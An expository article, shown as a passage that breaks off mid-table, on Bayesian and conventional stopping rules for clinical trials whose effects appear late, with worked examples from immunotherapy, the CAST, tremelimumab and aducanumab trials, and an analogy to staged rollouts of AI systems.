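# Bayesian stopping rules for effects that appear late, from clinical trials to staged AI deployment

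## Background: interim looks, survival data and staged rollouts

A stopping rule is a plan, fixed before a study begins, for ending the study early if the results so far are clear enough. Statisticians developed such rules for clinical trials, where patients may be taking a useless or dangerous treatment while the data come in. The rules are hardest to get right when a treatment takes months to work, because the early results cover a period in which no benefit could have appeared. With Bayesian stopping rules, statisticians specify in advance how long the delay might be, and base the decision on a prediction of the final result rather than on the current result alone. Organisations that introduce an AI system to one group of users after another face a similar decision at each step, since the system's benefits or harms may also appear late.

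### Five patients at an interim look

A randomised trial assigns patients by chance to the treatment or to a control group, which receives a placebo or the usual care. An interim analysis, or look, is an examination of the data before the trial's planned end. A trial may recruit for two years, so at an interim look some patients have a long record and others have only a few weeks of data.

The trials discussed here measure the time from a patient's entry to an outcome such as death or relapse, called the event. For an AI system, the event might be a confirmed serious harm to a user. The table shows five invented patients at an interim look 12 months after their trial opened.

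| Patient | Group | Entry | By month 12 | Contribution to the look |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Treated | Month 0 | Event at month 8 | Event after 8 months |
| B | Control | Month 1 | Event at month 5 | Event after 4 months |
| C | Treated | Month 3 | No event | Censored at 9 months |
| D | Control | Month 4 | Left the trial at month 10, no event | Censored at 6 months |
| E | Treated | Month 9 | No event | Censored at 3 months |

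Censoring means incomplete follow-up. C, D and E had no event up to a known date, and the analyst doesn't know what happened to them after it. Dropping them would discard 18 months of event-free observation, but counting them as successes would be wrong because E could relapse next week.

The hazard is the rate at which events occur at a given time among those who have not yet had one. If it is constant, we can estimate it simply by dividing the number of events by the total follow-up time. The treated patients had one event in 20 months, a hazard of 0.05 per month, and the controls had one in 10 months, or 0.10. Dividing the treated hazard by the control hazard gives a hazard ratio (HR) of 0.5, meaning that events occurred at half the rate under treatment. Two events are too few to prove anything, but the calculation is the same with two thousand. A single ratio is also an adequate summary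 only if the treatment works as well in a patient's first month as in the twelfth, which is false when the effect is delayed.

A survival curve plots the share of patients still event-free at each time since entry. For these five patients, it stays at 100% until B has an event at 4 months. E's follow-up has ended by then, so B is one of four patients still under observation, and the curve drops to 75%. At 8 months only A and C remain under observation, and A's event halves the curve to 37.5%.

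Trials commonly use the log-rank test to compare two groups. At each event, the test calculates how many treated patients would be expected to have the event if treatment made no difference. When B had an event, two of the four patients under observation were in the treated group, so the expected number was 0.5. When A had one, both remaining patients were in the treated group, so the expected number was 1. The treated group therefore had 1 event against 1.5 expected. Dividing the difference by its standard error gives a z-score of 1.0 in the treatment's favour, below the usual threshold of 1.96 for declaring a difference.

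### Error rates and information

Declaring an effect where none exists is a type I error, and trials usually cap its probability at 5%. The 1.96 threshold achieves this for a single test, but not when the statistician applies it at every look, because each look adds another chance of a false positive. The University of Washington's *Lecture 4*, teaching slides on interim monitoring, gives an error rate of 8.3% with two equally spaced looks and 14.2% with five. The standard solution is to require much stronger evidence at early looks. In the slides' example of a trial planned for 200 deaths, with looks after 58, 110 and 200, the z-score has to reach 4.00 at the first look, 2.81 at the second and 1.97 at the last.

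The information fraction is the number of events observed so far divided by the number planned for the final analysis, so at the first of those looks it is 58/200, or 0.29. It counts events rather than patients or months. *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025), a draft guideline from ICH, the international body that harmonises drug regulation, explains that statistical power in a trial that times events depends on how many events have occurred, not on how many people have enrolled. Power is the probability that a trial will detect an effect of a stated size if the effect is real, and 90% is a common target. Adding interim looks while keeping the same power need not require many more participants. In another of the University of Washington examples, a trial with 90% power needs 165 people per group with a single final analysis, and 168 with four looks and a strict threshold for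 stopping at the early ones. With a scheme that makes early stopping easier, it needs 195.

### Three reasons to stop

ACTG 076, an American and French trial of whether the drug AZT prevents mothers from passing HIV to their infants, stopped early because it had shown a benefit. The plan was to enroll 636 mother-infant pairs. When results were known for 363 births, 13 infants in the AZT group had HIV, compared with 40 in the placebo group, a z-score of 4.03. A trial that stops for benefit may have found a false positive, and doctors would then prescribe a drug that does nothing. ICH warns that even a correct stop leaves less information about safety, and that the estimated effect tends to be too large because trials stop when their data are most extreme.

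A futility stop ends a trial that is unlikely to show a benefit if it runs to completion. It saves money and spares patients a treatment that probably does not work. FDA's *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), draft guidance from the US drug regulator, identifies the false negative, abandoning a treatment that works, as the error to worry about. This mistake is hard to discover afterwards because the stop prevents anyone from collecting the data that would have revealed it. ICH generally recommends that futility rules be non-binding, so that those in charge can continue after a trial crosses the futility boundary, for instance because other outcomes look promising, without raising the type I error rate.

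A harm stop ends a trial because the data point to harm. FDA considers it usually appropriate to require less proof for this than for a finding of benefit. A false alarm deprives patients of a useful treatment, and frequent safety checks make false alarms more likely, but a missed harm injures people still in the trial. The guidance allows for exceptions, such as when a benefit seems to be emerging at the same time and it may be worth measuring the harm more precisely before acting.

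The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) is an example of stopping for harm. It tested whether drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats prevent sudden death after a heart attack, and many doctors were sure that they did. In September 1988 the trial's monitoring board saw 22 sudden deaths and cardiac arrests, 19 in one group and 3 in the other. The board had chosen not to know which group was taking the drugs, and it decided that the trial should continue in either case. By April 1989 there were 48 events, 35 of them in the same group as before. The board then asked for the labels and learned that this was the drug group. The z-score was 3.22 in the direction of harm, past the boundary of 2.97, and the board discontinued two of the three drugs at an information fraction of only 0.16. In the seven months between the two meetings, the drug group had 16 more events and the placebo group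 10.

### The data monitoring committee

CAST's board was what FDA calls a data monitoring committee, a group of experts who review the accumulating data and recommend that the trial continue, change or stop. The University of Washington slides describe a typical committee as three to nine outsiders who meet once or twice a year. The committee advises the sponsor (the company or institution responsible for the trial), which makes the final decision and almost always accepts the advice. Members should have no ongoing financial relationship with the sponsor apart from their fee, and should not redesign the trial once they have seen results by group.

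Often nobody else sees those results while the trial is running. One reason ICH gives is that investigators and patients who learned of a weak interim result could mistake it for reliable evidence of no effect. Enrolment would then fall, patients would stop taking the treatment or drop out, and the final result would become unreliable. This risk matters a great deal for slow treatments. The University of Washington slides, however, conclude from CAST that the committee's own members should know which group is which.

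Under the reporting guideline in *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a trial's protocol, written before the trial begins, should explain any interim analyses and stopping guidelines, and name who will see the results and who makes the final decision to stop. Instead of stopping the trial, a committee can recommend excluding the patients most at risk, changing the dose, or telling participants about a newly discovered danger.

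### Prior, posterior and prediction

A Bayesian analysis starts from a prior, a probability distribution representing the analyst's beliefs before the study. FDA's *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026), also a draft, describes how Bayes' theorem combines the prior with the likelihood, which links the unknown quantity to the data. The result is the posterior, the distribution updated with the data.

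Suppose an analyst thinks it equally likely that a treatment does nothing (HR 1) and that it halves the hazard (HR 0.5). With two groups of equal size, each new event falls in the treated group with probability 1/2 in the first case and about 1/3 in the second. Six events occur, two of them in the treated group. The probability of that split is 0.234 if the treatment does nothing and 0.329 if it works. Because the prior odds were even, the posterior probability that it works is 0.329 / (0.329 + 0.234), or 58%. With a prior probability of 20%, the posterior would be 26%.

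Now suppose the trial ends at 12 events and succeeds if no more than three of them occur in the treated group. Two already have, so the trial succeeds only if at most one of the next six does. The chance of that is 0.35 if the treatment works and 0.11 if it does not. Weighting these by the posterior gives 0.58 × 0.35 + 0.42 × 0.11, or about 25%. This is the predictive probability, the chance that the final analysis will succeed given the prior and the interim data.

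So the treatment probably works, but the trial will probably fail to show it. A futility rule can use either the probability that the treatment works or the probability that the trial will show it. ICH mentions both kinds of rule and accepts them alongside a conventional final test if the design still controls the type I error rate. Its members have not fully agreed, however, on how widely to use Bayesian methods. The example also assumes that the treatment acts from the first day. If it acts only after six months and most of the six events came earlier, those events provide far less evidence about whether it works.

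### Staged rollouts and two questions

A staged rollout gives an AI system to successively larger groups, with a decision between stages. A cohort is a group of people or sites first exposed at about the same time. For example, a hospital chain might install an AI assistant in three hospitals in January and ten more in April, and plan to add the rest in October. At a review in July, the first cohort would have six months of exposure and the second would have three, so the first cohort's head start (g) would be three months.

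The hospitals have staggered entry, as the patients did. If the assistant causes harm that takes five months to appear, for example because doctors slowly lose the habit of checking its suggestions, only the first cohort can have shown it by July. The ten newer hospitals may have no recorded harm, but their records are as uninformative as patient E's three months.

The July review could raise two different questions. One is whether to end a pilot that has shown no gain yet, which resembles a futility stop. The mistake to avoid is dropping a system that would have produced gains once staff had learned to use it. Continuing the pilot mostly uses time and money.

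The other question is whether to withdraw a system, or refuse to expand it, because harm may appear later. This resembles stopping a trial for harm, but there can be much less evidence. CAST's board had data on 35 events in the drug group, whereas the hospital chain may have none. A late benefit makes the early data look worse than the truth, which is a reason for patience, but a late harm makes them look better. If the chain keeps expanding while it waits, more patients are exposed before the first harm is detected.

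## Why an early look misleads when the effect comes late

Cancer immunotherapy is the best-known case of a late benefit. These drugs prompt the patient's immune system to attack the tumour, and that response can take months to build. Until it does, treated patients die at about the same rate as the controls. An interim analysis pools deaths from this period with later deaths, so a drug that works can look weak or useless. We can calculate how weak it will look from the mix of early and late deaths.

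### How early events dilute the effect

Let T be the delay, counted from each patient's own entry, and let HR* be the hazard ratio once the delay has passed. With two groups of equal size, an event before T is as likely to occur in one group as in the other. An event after T occurs in the treated group with probability HR*/(1 + HR*), which is 41% if HR* is 0.693. The log-rank test and the usual estimate of the hazard ratio give every event about the same weight. If d₁ events came before T and d₂ came after it, the estimate therefore centres on

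log(average HR) ≈ (d₁ × 0 + d₂ × log HR*) / (d₁ + d₂)

The zero is the logarithm of 1, the hazard ratio during the delay. Equivalently, the average HR is HR* raised to a power equal to the share of events that came after the delay. The approximation works well when the effect is moderate and the two groups stay about the same size.

The statisticians Edward Korn and Boris Freidlin studied futility rules for immunotherapy trials in 2018. In one of their examples, 680 patients enter a trial over 12 months, and half of the controls have an event within 12 months of entry. The treatment has no effect for the first three months, then cuts the hazard to 0.693 times that of the controls. The final analysis comes after 512 events.

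In both groups, 15.9% of patients (108 people) have an event in their first three months. By month 15 every patient has passed the three-month point, so only late events occur after that.

| Look | Month | Events | In first 3 months after entry | Later | Average HR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 15.4 | 256 | 108 | 148 | 0.81 |
| Second | 22.9 | 384 | 108 | 276 | 0.77 |
| Final | 34.9 | 512 | 108 | 404 | 0.75 |

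At the first look, 58% of the events are late, so the expected hazard ratio is 0.693^0.58, or 0.81. Even the final analysis doesn't show the full effect, because it still includes the 108 early events.

Korn and Freidlin found in simulations that fast recruitment makes the problem worse. Patients who enter at about the same time are also in the delay period at about the same time. If the same 680 patients entered over 34 months, only a third of the first 256 events would be early, and the average HR at that look would be 0.78.

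Late harm is diluted in the same way. If a treatment doubled the hazard after the delay, the mix of events at the first look would give an average hazard ratio of about 1.5 instead of 2.

### A trial planned without the delay

In Korn and Freidlin's example, the treatment is strong enough after month 3 to make up for its slow start, so the final average HR is 0.75 and the trial has 90.5% power. *Statistical issues and challenges in immuno-oncology* (Chen, 2013) examines a case in which the later effect doesn't make up for the delay. Chen, a statistician at the drug company Bristol-Myers Squibb, started with a trial of 680 patients and 512 events, which has 90% power if the HR is 0.75 from the first day. He then simulated 10,000 trials in which the HR was 1 for three months and 0.75 after that.

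Power fell from 90% to 70%. The formula gives nearly the same answer, because the final average HR is about 0.80 and 512 events are too few to detect that reliably. Changing the interim rule cannot recover the lost power, since the loss occurs even when the trial runs to the end.

Chen also simulated a look at half the events, with strict boundaries that require strong evidence early on. The delay raised the probability of stopping this effective treatment for futility from 1% to 8%, and lowered the probability of stopping early for success from 25% to 6%. Both changes are for the worse, but only a futility stop discards a working drug.

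### What simple futility rules cost

*Futility Monitoring in Clinical Trials* describes an old, simple rule proposed by Wieand and colleagues. The committee looks at the data once, when half of the required deaths have occurred, and should seriously discuss stopping if more people have died on the experimental treatment than in the control group. Korn and Freidlin examined a version that adds a second look at three quarters of the events and stops the trial at either look if the observed hazard ratio is above 1.

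At the first look, with 256 events, the standard error of the log hazard ratio (HR) is about 2 divided by the square root of 256, or 0.125. The expected log HR is log 0.81, or −0.21, which is 1.7 standard errors below zero. The observed HR will therefore be above 1 by chance in about 4.6% of trials, compared with about 1% if the HR were constant at 0.75.

A more elaborate method is beta-spending. Beta is the probability of missing a real effect, and the designer decides how much of it to allot to wrongful stops at each look. The designer can calculate the boundaries from the delayed effect, which makes them lenient while the expected benefit is small. With a total allowance of 2.5% for wrongful stops, and very little of it allotted to early looks, the trial in the example stops at the first look only if the observed HR exceeds 1.18, and at the second only if it exceeds 0.98.

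| Rule | Useless treatment stopped at first look | Useless treatment stopped by second look | Effective treatment stopped by second look | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No futility rule | – | – | – | 90.5% |
| Stop if HR is above 1 | 50% | 60% | 4.7% | 88.4% |
| Beta-spending | 10% | 58% | 1.0% | 90.3% |

If a treatment does nothing, the observed HR at 384 events exceeds the limit of 0.98 in 58% of trials. So by the second look, beta-spending has stopped nearly as many trials of useless treatments as the simpler rule, with almost no loss of power. However, most of those trials run about six months longer before they stop. Neither rule reduces enrolment in this example, because recruitment ends at month 12.

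The simpler rule wrongly stops 4.7% of trials but reduces power by only 2.1 percentage points, because more than half of those trials would have failed at the final analysis. Nearly all of the wrongful stops happen at the first look. If the committee applied the rule only at the second look, it would stop only 0.5% of effective treatments and still stop half of the useless ones.

Korn and Freidlin therefore proposed that monitoring begin only once at least half of the planned events have occurred and at least two thirds of the observed events have come more than three months after the patient's entry. The example meets the second requirement at about 325 events, between months 19 and 20, when the 108 early events make up a third of the total. Waiting until then cuts the chance of wrongly stopping at the first look from 4.6% to 1.4%.

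Other rules can start monitoring too soon. *Futility Monitoring in Clinical Trials* also describes a method by Freidlin and colleagues that begins monitoring once an observed HR of 1 would statistically exclude the effect the trial was designed to detect. In a trial with 90% power, this happens at 37% of the planned events. At that point in the example, just over half of the events come from the first three months, when even an excellent drug would show an HR of 1.

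The two-thirds condition works only if the assumed delay is about right. Suppose the true delay is six months, but the committee still counts events from month 3. At 325 events, about 199 would come from the period before the treatment took effect, and the average HR would be 0.87. The committee would stop about 10% of trials of effective treatments at that look. Many of those trials would have failed anyway, because the longer delay cuts power to about 72%, but the rule would be much less safe than the designer had promised.

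An early look is even more misleading when the treatment starts out worse than the control. If treated patients had a 20% higher hazard for the first three months, the chance of a wrongful stop at 256 events would be about 18%. Korn and Freidlin singled out this situation as one in which some standard rules lose an unacceptable amount of power. A treatment can start out worse in this way when an immunotherapy is tested against an active drug that works immediately.

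### Conditional power depends on the assumed future

Many committees look at conditional power instead of the observed HR. Conditional power is the probability that the final analysis will succeed, given the data so far and an assumed effect for the rest of the trial. Committees often assume that the rest of the trial will resemble the interim data, and stop if conditional power is below 20%.

In the Korn and Freidlin example, the trial succeeds if the observed HR at the final analysis is about 0.84 or lower. Suppose the HR at the first look is 0.95. About one in ten trials of the effective treatment would have a first result at least this poor. For the trial to succeed, the HR over the remaining 256 events would then have to be about 0.74 or lower.

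If the committee assumes that the HR will stay at 0.95, conditional power is 3% and the trial stops. But all patients have now been in the trial for more than three months, so every remaining event will come after the delay. If the HR for those events is 0.693, the same data give a conditional power of 72%.

The committee still shouldn't simply use the second figure. If the treatment is useless, the chance of success is 1%, and an investigator who believes in a drug can make almost any disappointing interim result look promising by assuming a strong later effect. The interim data have to count against that belief too. Predictive probability does this by averaging the chance of success over the possible effects, weighting each by its posterior probability.

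### Repeated events

The same bias appears in trials that count repeated events, such as flare-ups of a lung disease. The standard analysis divides each group's events by its total follow-up time, which treats the rate as constant. *FLEX-CP-DT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows why this fails at an interim look. Every patient contributes follow-up to the first weeks of treatment, but only those who entered early contribute to the later months, so the early period has too much weight. By the end of the trial, nearly everyone has completed treatment and the weights even out.

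Their method divides the treatment period into intervals and estimates the event rate in each group for each interval. It then weights the estimates by interval length, as the final analysis would, and calculates conditional power from the result. Statisticians don't need to know the exact delay, because they specify several possible sets of intervals in advance and choose one at the interim look using a standard measure of fit that penalises complicated models.

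Wang and colleagues simulated trials with 1,200 patients and a year of treatment. In every scenario, the drug reduced events by 25% over the full year. The table shows the share of trials in which conditional power fell below 20% at an interim look taken when 30% of patients had completed 24 weeks. The middle method applies the standard model only to patients with at least six months of follow-up.

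| Reduction in events over the year | Standard model | Standard model, at least 6 months' follow-up | FLEX-CP-DT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% throughout | 11.1% | 15.7% | 13.8% |
| None for 3 months, then 33% | 33.4% | 22.9% | 19.4% |
| None for 4 months, then 37.5% | 43.5% | 27.6% | 18.9% |
| None for 4 months, 20% for 4, then 55% | 55.3% | 40.6% | 29.8% |

Excluding patients with short follow-up reduces the bias but discards data. With a nine-month minimum, wrongful stops in the third scenario rise again, to 30.2%. FLEX-CP-DT uses every patient's data and loses little when there is no delay. But it still stops almost a third of the effective drugs in the last scenario, where most of the benefit comes in the final four months and few patients have reached them. All three delayed scenarios also favor FLEX-CP-DT, because in each one a model it could choose from had exactly the right change points.

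A bigger gap in this evidence is that all the simulated drugs work. A method can avoid wrongly stopping trials for futility by hardly ever stopping them, and these simulations don't measure how often FLEX-CP-DT would stop a trial of a useless drug.

Wang and colleagues also built a simulation around a real trial of brensocatib, a drug for the lung disease bronchiectasis. The treated and placebo groups had similar numbers of flare-ups until about week 20, but by the end of the year the drug had reduced flare-ups by about 20%. With an interim look after 30% of patients had completed 24 weeks, the standard model would have led to a futility stop in 33.8% of simulated trials, and FLEX-CP-DT in 24.0%. Waiting until 30% had completed all 52 weeks reduced these stops more than changing the model did, to 15.2% with the standard model and 9.1% with FLEX-CP-DT.

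### When futility monitoring is worth having

Despite these problems, Korn and Freidlin support futility looks in trials with a delayed effect, though some trialists question whether such trials should have them at all. They found that a suitably cautious rule reduced power only negligibly across the situations they simulated, including those in which the treatment was worse at first. Without such a rule, patients would go on receiving useless and possibly toxic drugs.

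The argument is convincing for advanced cancer, where most events happen within a year or two and the delay lasts a few months. It is weaker for adjuvant breast cancer treatment, which patients receive after surgery to prevent a relapse. Women with the common type that responds to hormones may take the drugs for five years, and relapses continue for at least 20 years.

Suppose an adjuvant drug prevents only relapses after year 5, in patients who relapse at a rate of 2% a year. About 9.5% of them would relapse before the drug could make any difference, so an early look would judge it mostly on relapses it was never expected to prevent. The committee would have to wait nearly 17 years for those early relapses to shrink to a third of the total. Everyone would have finished a five-year course long before then, so a futility stop would save only the cost of further follow-up and could not spare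 anyone in the trial from taking the drug.

Chen also mentions a weighted log-rank test that gives late events more influence, and recommends it as an exploratory analysis. Such a test has more power when the benefit comes late, but one that gives early events very little weight would also largely discount early harm.

### Tremelimumab: a late improvement, but no proven benefit

Tremelimumab is an antibody that releases a brake on the immune system. *Phase III Randomized Clinical Trial Comparing Tremelimumab With Standard-of-Care Chemotherapy* (Ribas, Kefford and colleagues, 2013) reports a trial in 655 patients with advanced melanoma. The investigators expected a lag before the immune response, so they let patients stay on the drug even if the first scan showed that the cancer had grown. Their statistical plan did not account for this lag. They planned the final analysis after 537 deaths,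 enough for 90% power if the hazard ratio was 0.75, and interim looks after about one third and two thirds of those deaths.

At the second look, in March 2008, 340 patients had died and the hazard ratio was 0.96. The P-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if the treatments were equally good, was 0.73. MDedge, a medical news outlet, reported that any P-value above 0.473 crossed the boundary for futility. The monitoring committee advised stopping, according to *Phase III open label randomized comparative study of tremelimumab*, an early report of the results.

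The trial is unusually informative because recruitment had ended eight months before the futility stop and the investigators kept recording deaths after it. By October 2010 there had been 534 deaths, and the hazard ratio had improved to 0.88 (P = 0.127). Median survival was 12.6 months with tremelimumab and 10.7 with chemotherapy. About one patient in ten responded in each arm, but the responses lasted a median of 35.8 months with tremelimumab and 13.7 with chemotherapy.

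Chen cites the trial as a reason to reconsider standard interim analyses in immunotherapy. The later data fit a delayed effect. The two results imply an HR of about 0.76 for the 194 deaths after the interim look, close to the planned 0.75. But the drop from 0.96 is only about 1.3 standard errors, so it could also be due to chance.

The committee's prediction was also right. For the trial to succeed after its weak start, the HR among the remaining deaths would have had to be about 0.67. The trial didn't show that the drug prolongs survival, so it isn't an example of a futility stop that discarded a proven treatment.

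Ribas and colleagues offer explanations for the failure that are unrelated to delay. At least 14% of the chemotherapy group, and probably more, later received ipilimumab, a similar antibody that prolonged survival in other trials. This would have helped the controls and hidden some of tremelimumab's benefit. The trial also excluded patients with very high levels of an enzyme that signals advanced disease, which may have made the control group's results unusually good. The dosing schedule may also have been wrong.

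### Aducanumab: a changing dose and a pooled prediction

Aducanumab is an antibody that removes amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. Two identically designed trials, EMERGE and ENGAGE, tested it in about 1,640 patients each. They measured decline on a scale of memory and daily functioning after 78 weeks. In March 2019, Biogen announced that it and its partner Eisai were ending both trials because a futility analysis had indicated that the trials were unlikely to succeed (Biogen, 2019).

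Seven months later Biogen reversed its position and said it would apply for approval. According to Alzforum, a news site on Alzheimer's research, the company explained that the futility analysis had not properly allowed for two late changes to the protocol. The larger dataset contained 65% more observations, all collected before the announcement. In EMERGE, patients on the high dose declined 22% less than those on placebo, a statistically significant difference. In ENGAGE, they declined 2% more.

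The rule was to stop if conditional power was below 20% for both doses in both trials. To predict the remaining results, the statisticians pooled the two trials, assuming the drug would work about equally well in each. The interim data already contradicted that assumption, since high-dose patients had declined 18% less than the placebo group in EMERGE and 15% more in ENGAGE. When the statisticians later repeated the calculation separately for each trial, conditional power for the high dose was 59% in EMERGE and 0% in ENGAGE. Under the rule, the 59% would have been enough to keep both trials going.

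The statisticians had also assumed that patients who enrolled later would benefit as much as those who enrolled earlier. But in 2017 the investigators had raised the target dose from 6 to 10 mg/kg for carriers of a gene variant, who made up about two thirds of the participants. EMERGE had started later and enrolled more patients after the change. Many of the early patients had received a lower dose, so their results were a poor predictor of how later patients would do. A developer who updates an AI system between the stages of a rollout creates the same problem.

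This problem differs from a delayed effect. The futility analysis used patients who had enrolled early enough to complete the 78 weeks, so short follow-up did not dilute their results. A model with a delay parameter would not have revealed the cause, and might even have made the effect of the stronger dose look like a slow response to the old one.

Even considering the dose, much of the difference between the two trials remains unexplained. In later analyses, Biogen excluded the first 800 patients in each trial and found similar benefits in both, with 29% less decline in ENGAGE and 24% less in EMERGE. But the company chose these analyses after seeing the results. Eight of the nine ENGAGE patients who deteriorated exceptionally fast on the high dose were also among the first 800, so excluding that group removed them along with the lower doses. The FDA's clinical reviewers still accepted Biogen's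 account.

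## Putting the delay and partial follow-up into a Bayesian model

Korn and Freidlin's cautious futility rule protects a slow-acting treatment only if the designer has guessed the delay about right, and nobody knows the delay before the trial. A Bayesian model treats both the delay (T) and the later effect (HR*) as unknown, gives each a prior, and updates the two jointly on the interim data. For this to work, a patient with two months of follow-up must influence the result less than a patient with a year, and in some cases not at all.

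### What each patient adds to the likelihood

In *Adaptive clinical trial design with delayed treatment effects using elicited prior distributions*, Salsbury, Oakley and colleagues (2025) set the treated hazard equal to the control hazard until T, and to HR* times the control hazard after it. Suppose the control hazard is a constant 0.1 per month and T is three months. The probability of staying event-free up to a given month is exp(−H), where H, the cumulative hazard, is the sum of the monthly hazards up to that point. For a treated patient at month 8, H is 0.3 for the three months of delay plus 0.5 × HR* for the five months after it.

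A censored patient contributes this probability to the likelihood. A patient with an event contributes the same probability multiplied by the hazard at the time of the event.

| Treated patient | Contribution | If HR* = 1 | If HR* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event at month 2 | 0.1 × exp(−0.2) | 0.082 | 0.082 |
| Event at month 8 | 0.1 × HR* × exp(−0.3 − 0.5 × HR*) | 0.045 | 0.029 |
| Censored at month 2 | exp(−0.2) | 0.819 | 0.819 |
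| Censored at month 8 | exp(−0.3 − 0.5 × HR*) | 0.449 | 0.577 |

The likelihood for the whole trial is the product of the patients' contributions. The event at month 8 is only 0.64 times as probable if HR* is 0.5 as it is if HR* is 1, so it counts against the treatment. The patient who is still event-free at month 8 counts in its favour, by a factor of 1.28.

HR* does not appear in the two rows for month 2, so adding a thousand such patients would leave its posterior the same as its prior. These patients do help to estimate the control hazard, since a treated patient in the delay period is in effect an extra control.

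When T is also unknown, early data can matter a little, because the delay might be only one month, and an event at month 2 would then fall after it. A weak effect that starts at once can also fit the data about as well as a strong effect that starts late, because both can produce the same average hazard ratio. We can distinguish them only by when the events happen, and it takes many events to see a pattern.

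Hazards are rarely constant, so instead of the constant hazard in this example, Salsbury and colleagues use a Weibull distribution, which lets the hazard rise or fall steadily over time. They fitted it to patients in three earlier lung cancer trials who took docetaxel, the standard chemotherapy. In the fitted curve, the hazard of death climbs from about 5% per month after one month to about 9% after a year, and median survival is about 10 months. They assume the treated hazard follows a curve of the same shape, so HR* stays constant after the delay.

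The same team checked this assumption in an earlier paper, Salsbury, Oakley and colleagues (2023), *Assurance methods for designing a clinical trial with a delayed treatment effect*. In three sets of data from immunotherapy trials, letting the treated curve have its own shape improved the fit slightly but left the calculated power almost identical. That is reassuring for drugs of this kind, but the comparison doesn't cover an effect that builds up gradually or fades later.

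### A prior for whether, when and how much

Putting a prior only on the delay would mean assuming that the treatment works. Salsbury and colleagues therefore start with the probability that the two survival curves separate at all. In their example, a planned lung cancer trial, an imaginary expert puts this at 0.9. If the curves do separate, the expert gives a probability of 0.7 that they do so after a delay. Together, these figures give three scenarios: no separation (probability 0.1), immediate separation (0.27) and delayed separation (0.63).

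| Scenario | Probability | Delay (T) | Post-delay hazard ratio (HR*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | 10% | Irrelevant | 1 |
| Immediate effect | 27% | 0 | Quartiles 0.70, 0.80 and 0.85 |
| Delayed effect | 63% | Quartiles 2, 3 and 4 months | Quartiles 0.70, 0.80 and 0.85 |

The quartiles for T mean that the expert sees a 25% chance that the delay is under two months, a 50% chance that it is under three and a 75% chance that it is under four. Salsbury and colleagues fit a gamma distribution, a flexible curve for positive quantities, to each set of quartiles. The fit for T is close, and it implies a chance of about 6% that a delay, if there is one, lasts longer than six months.

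The fit for HR* is looser, with quartiles of about 0.71, 0.78 and 0.87. The expert's lower quartile is further from the median than the upper one, while a gamma distribution has its upper quartile further away. The fitted curve also gives a 4% to 5% probability that HR* is above 1, which would mean the treatment becomes harmful after the delay, although Salsbury and colleagues define HR* as a benefit.

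With this prior, seeing no early difference between the two groups only slightly lowers the probability that the treatment works. Suppose that early data rule out an immediate effect, and that any delayed effect would not have appeared within the follow-up so far. Only the first and third scenarios remain, so the probability that the treatment works falls from 90% to 63/(63 + 10), or 86%. Continuing to wait for an effect on this basis is justified only if the 0.9 and the 0.7 were reasonable figures to begin with.

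### Questioning the experts

In their 2023 paper, Salsbury and colleagues first ask the expert for the probability that the curves separate, meaning the true curves for all such patients rather than the jagged ones from a single trial. Assuming they do separate, the expert then gives the probability of a delay, quartiles for its length if there is one, and finally quartiles for the hazard ratio once the treatment has begun to work. The team asks about hazard ratios instead of median survival because it found that experts preferred to think in hazard ratios.

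After fitting a curve, the interviewer tells the expert what it implies. For instance, an expert who gave quartiles of 3, 4 and 5 months would hear that the fitted quartiles are 3.03, 3.95 and 5.05, and could object. When there are several experts, the team recommends SHELF, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework. Each expert answers alone, then the group compares and discusses the answers and tries to agree on the distribution that a rational, impartial observer of the discussion would hold.

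Even a careful interview can produce a bad prior. The questions build on one another, so an expert who has already allowed a 10% chance of no effect may let the same doubt shift their estimate of the hazard ratio towards 1, counting it twice. The method also assumes that the length of the delay is independent of the strength of the later effect. If treatments with longer delays tend to have stronger effects, the interviewer needs a more elaborate procedure to ask about the two together.

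An expert's answers can be inconsistent with each other. Cai and Pan (2025), in *A Bayesian Optimal Phase II Design for Randomized Immunotherapy Trials*, illustrate their method with three experts who agree that a delay must be between 2 and 2.5 months. Expert B gives a mean of 2.1 months and a median of 2.3, which is impossible. If half of the probability lies at 2.3 or above and the rest cannot lie below 2, the mean must be at least 2.15. Cai and Pan's software still produced a prior, which was almost flat across the range. The flatness is better read as a sign that the means and medians added almost nothing to the two limits, although Cai and Pan take it as a sign of strong agreement.

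Hard limits on the prior are risky. If the prior confines the delay to between 2 and 2.5 months and the true delay is four months, no amount of data can move the posterior there. A gamma distribution avoids this problem because it has no upper limit, though an overconfident expert can still make its tail too thin.

Salsbury and colleagues suggest a quick test of how much the prior affects the result. The posterior is represented by thousands of sampled values of T, HR* and the control hazard. To try another prior, the analyst reweights each sample by the ratio of its new prior probability to its old one and recalculates the result. The analyst can also weaken the original prior in steps until it is flat. If a few samples end up with most of the weight, the two priors differ too much for this shortcut, and the analyst has to run the full model again. The test would be even more necessary for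 an AI rollout, because there may be no earlier trials from which to estimate a delay.

### DTE-BOP2: a version with an exact formula

Cai and Pan's DTE-BOP2 design is for phase II trials, the mid-sized studies used to decide whether to test a treatment in a large one. They assume that the control hazard is constant, and that the treated hazard is constant at a different level after the delay. This piecewise exponential model is cruder than a Weibull curve, but it reduces the trial's data to two event counts and two totals of follow-up time.

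Total follow-up time is called total time on test, and there are two such totals. The first covers time under the control hazard, for controls throughout and for treated patients before T. The second covers treated patients after T. If T is two months, a treated patient followed for seven months adds two months to the first total and five to the second.

The prior for each hazard is a gamma distribution with parameters *a* and *b*, which is roughly equivalent to having already seen *a* events in *b* months. After *D* events in *F* months, the posterior is a gamma distribution with parameters *a* + *D* and *b* + *F*.

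Let A₀ and M₀ be the updated events and months at the control hazard, and A₁ and M₁ the same for the post-delay hazard. The probability that the treatment is worse than the control once the delay has passed is then

P(worse) = P(K < M₀ / (M₀ + M₁)), where K follows a Beta(A₀, A₁) distribution

K lies between 0 and 1, and its average is the share of events that occurred at the control hazard. The formula compares that average with the share of follow-up time at the control hazard. If the share of events is smaller than the share of time, the treatment looks worse.

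An invented trial has ten patients in each group. The controls have six events in 60 patient-months of follow-up. In the treated group, five patients have events, at months 1, 3, 4, 5 and 10, and the other five are event-free when last seen at months 7, 8, 9, 11 and 12. The prior for each hazard is equivalent to observing one event in ten patient-months.

| | If T = 2 months | If T = 6 months |
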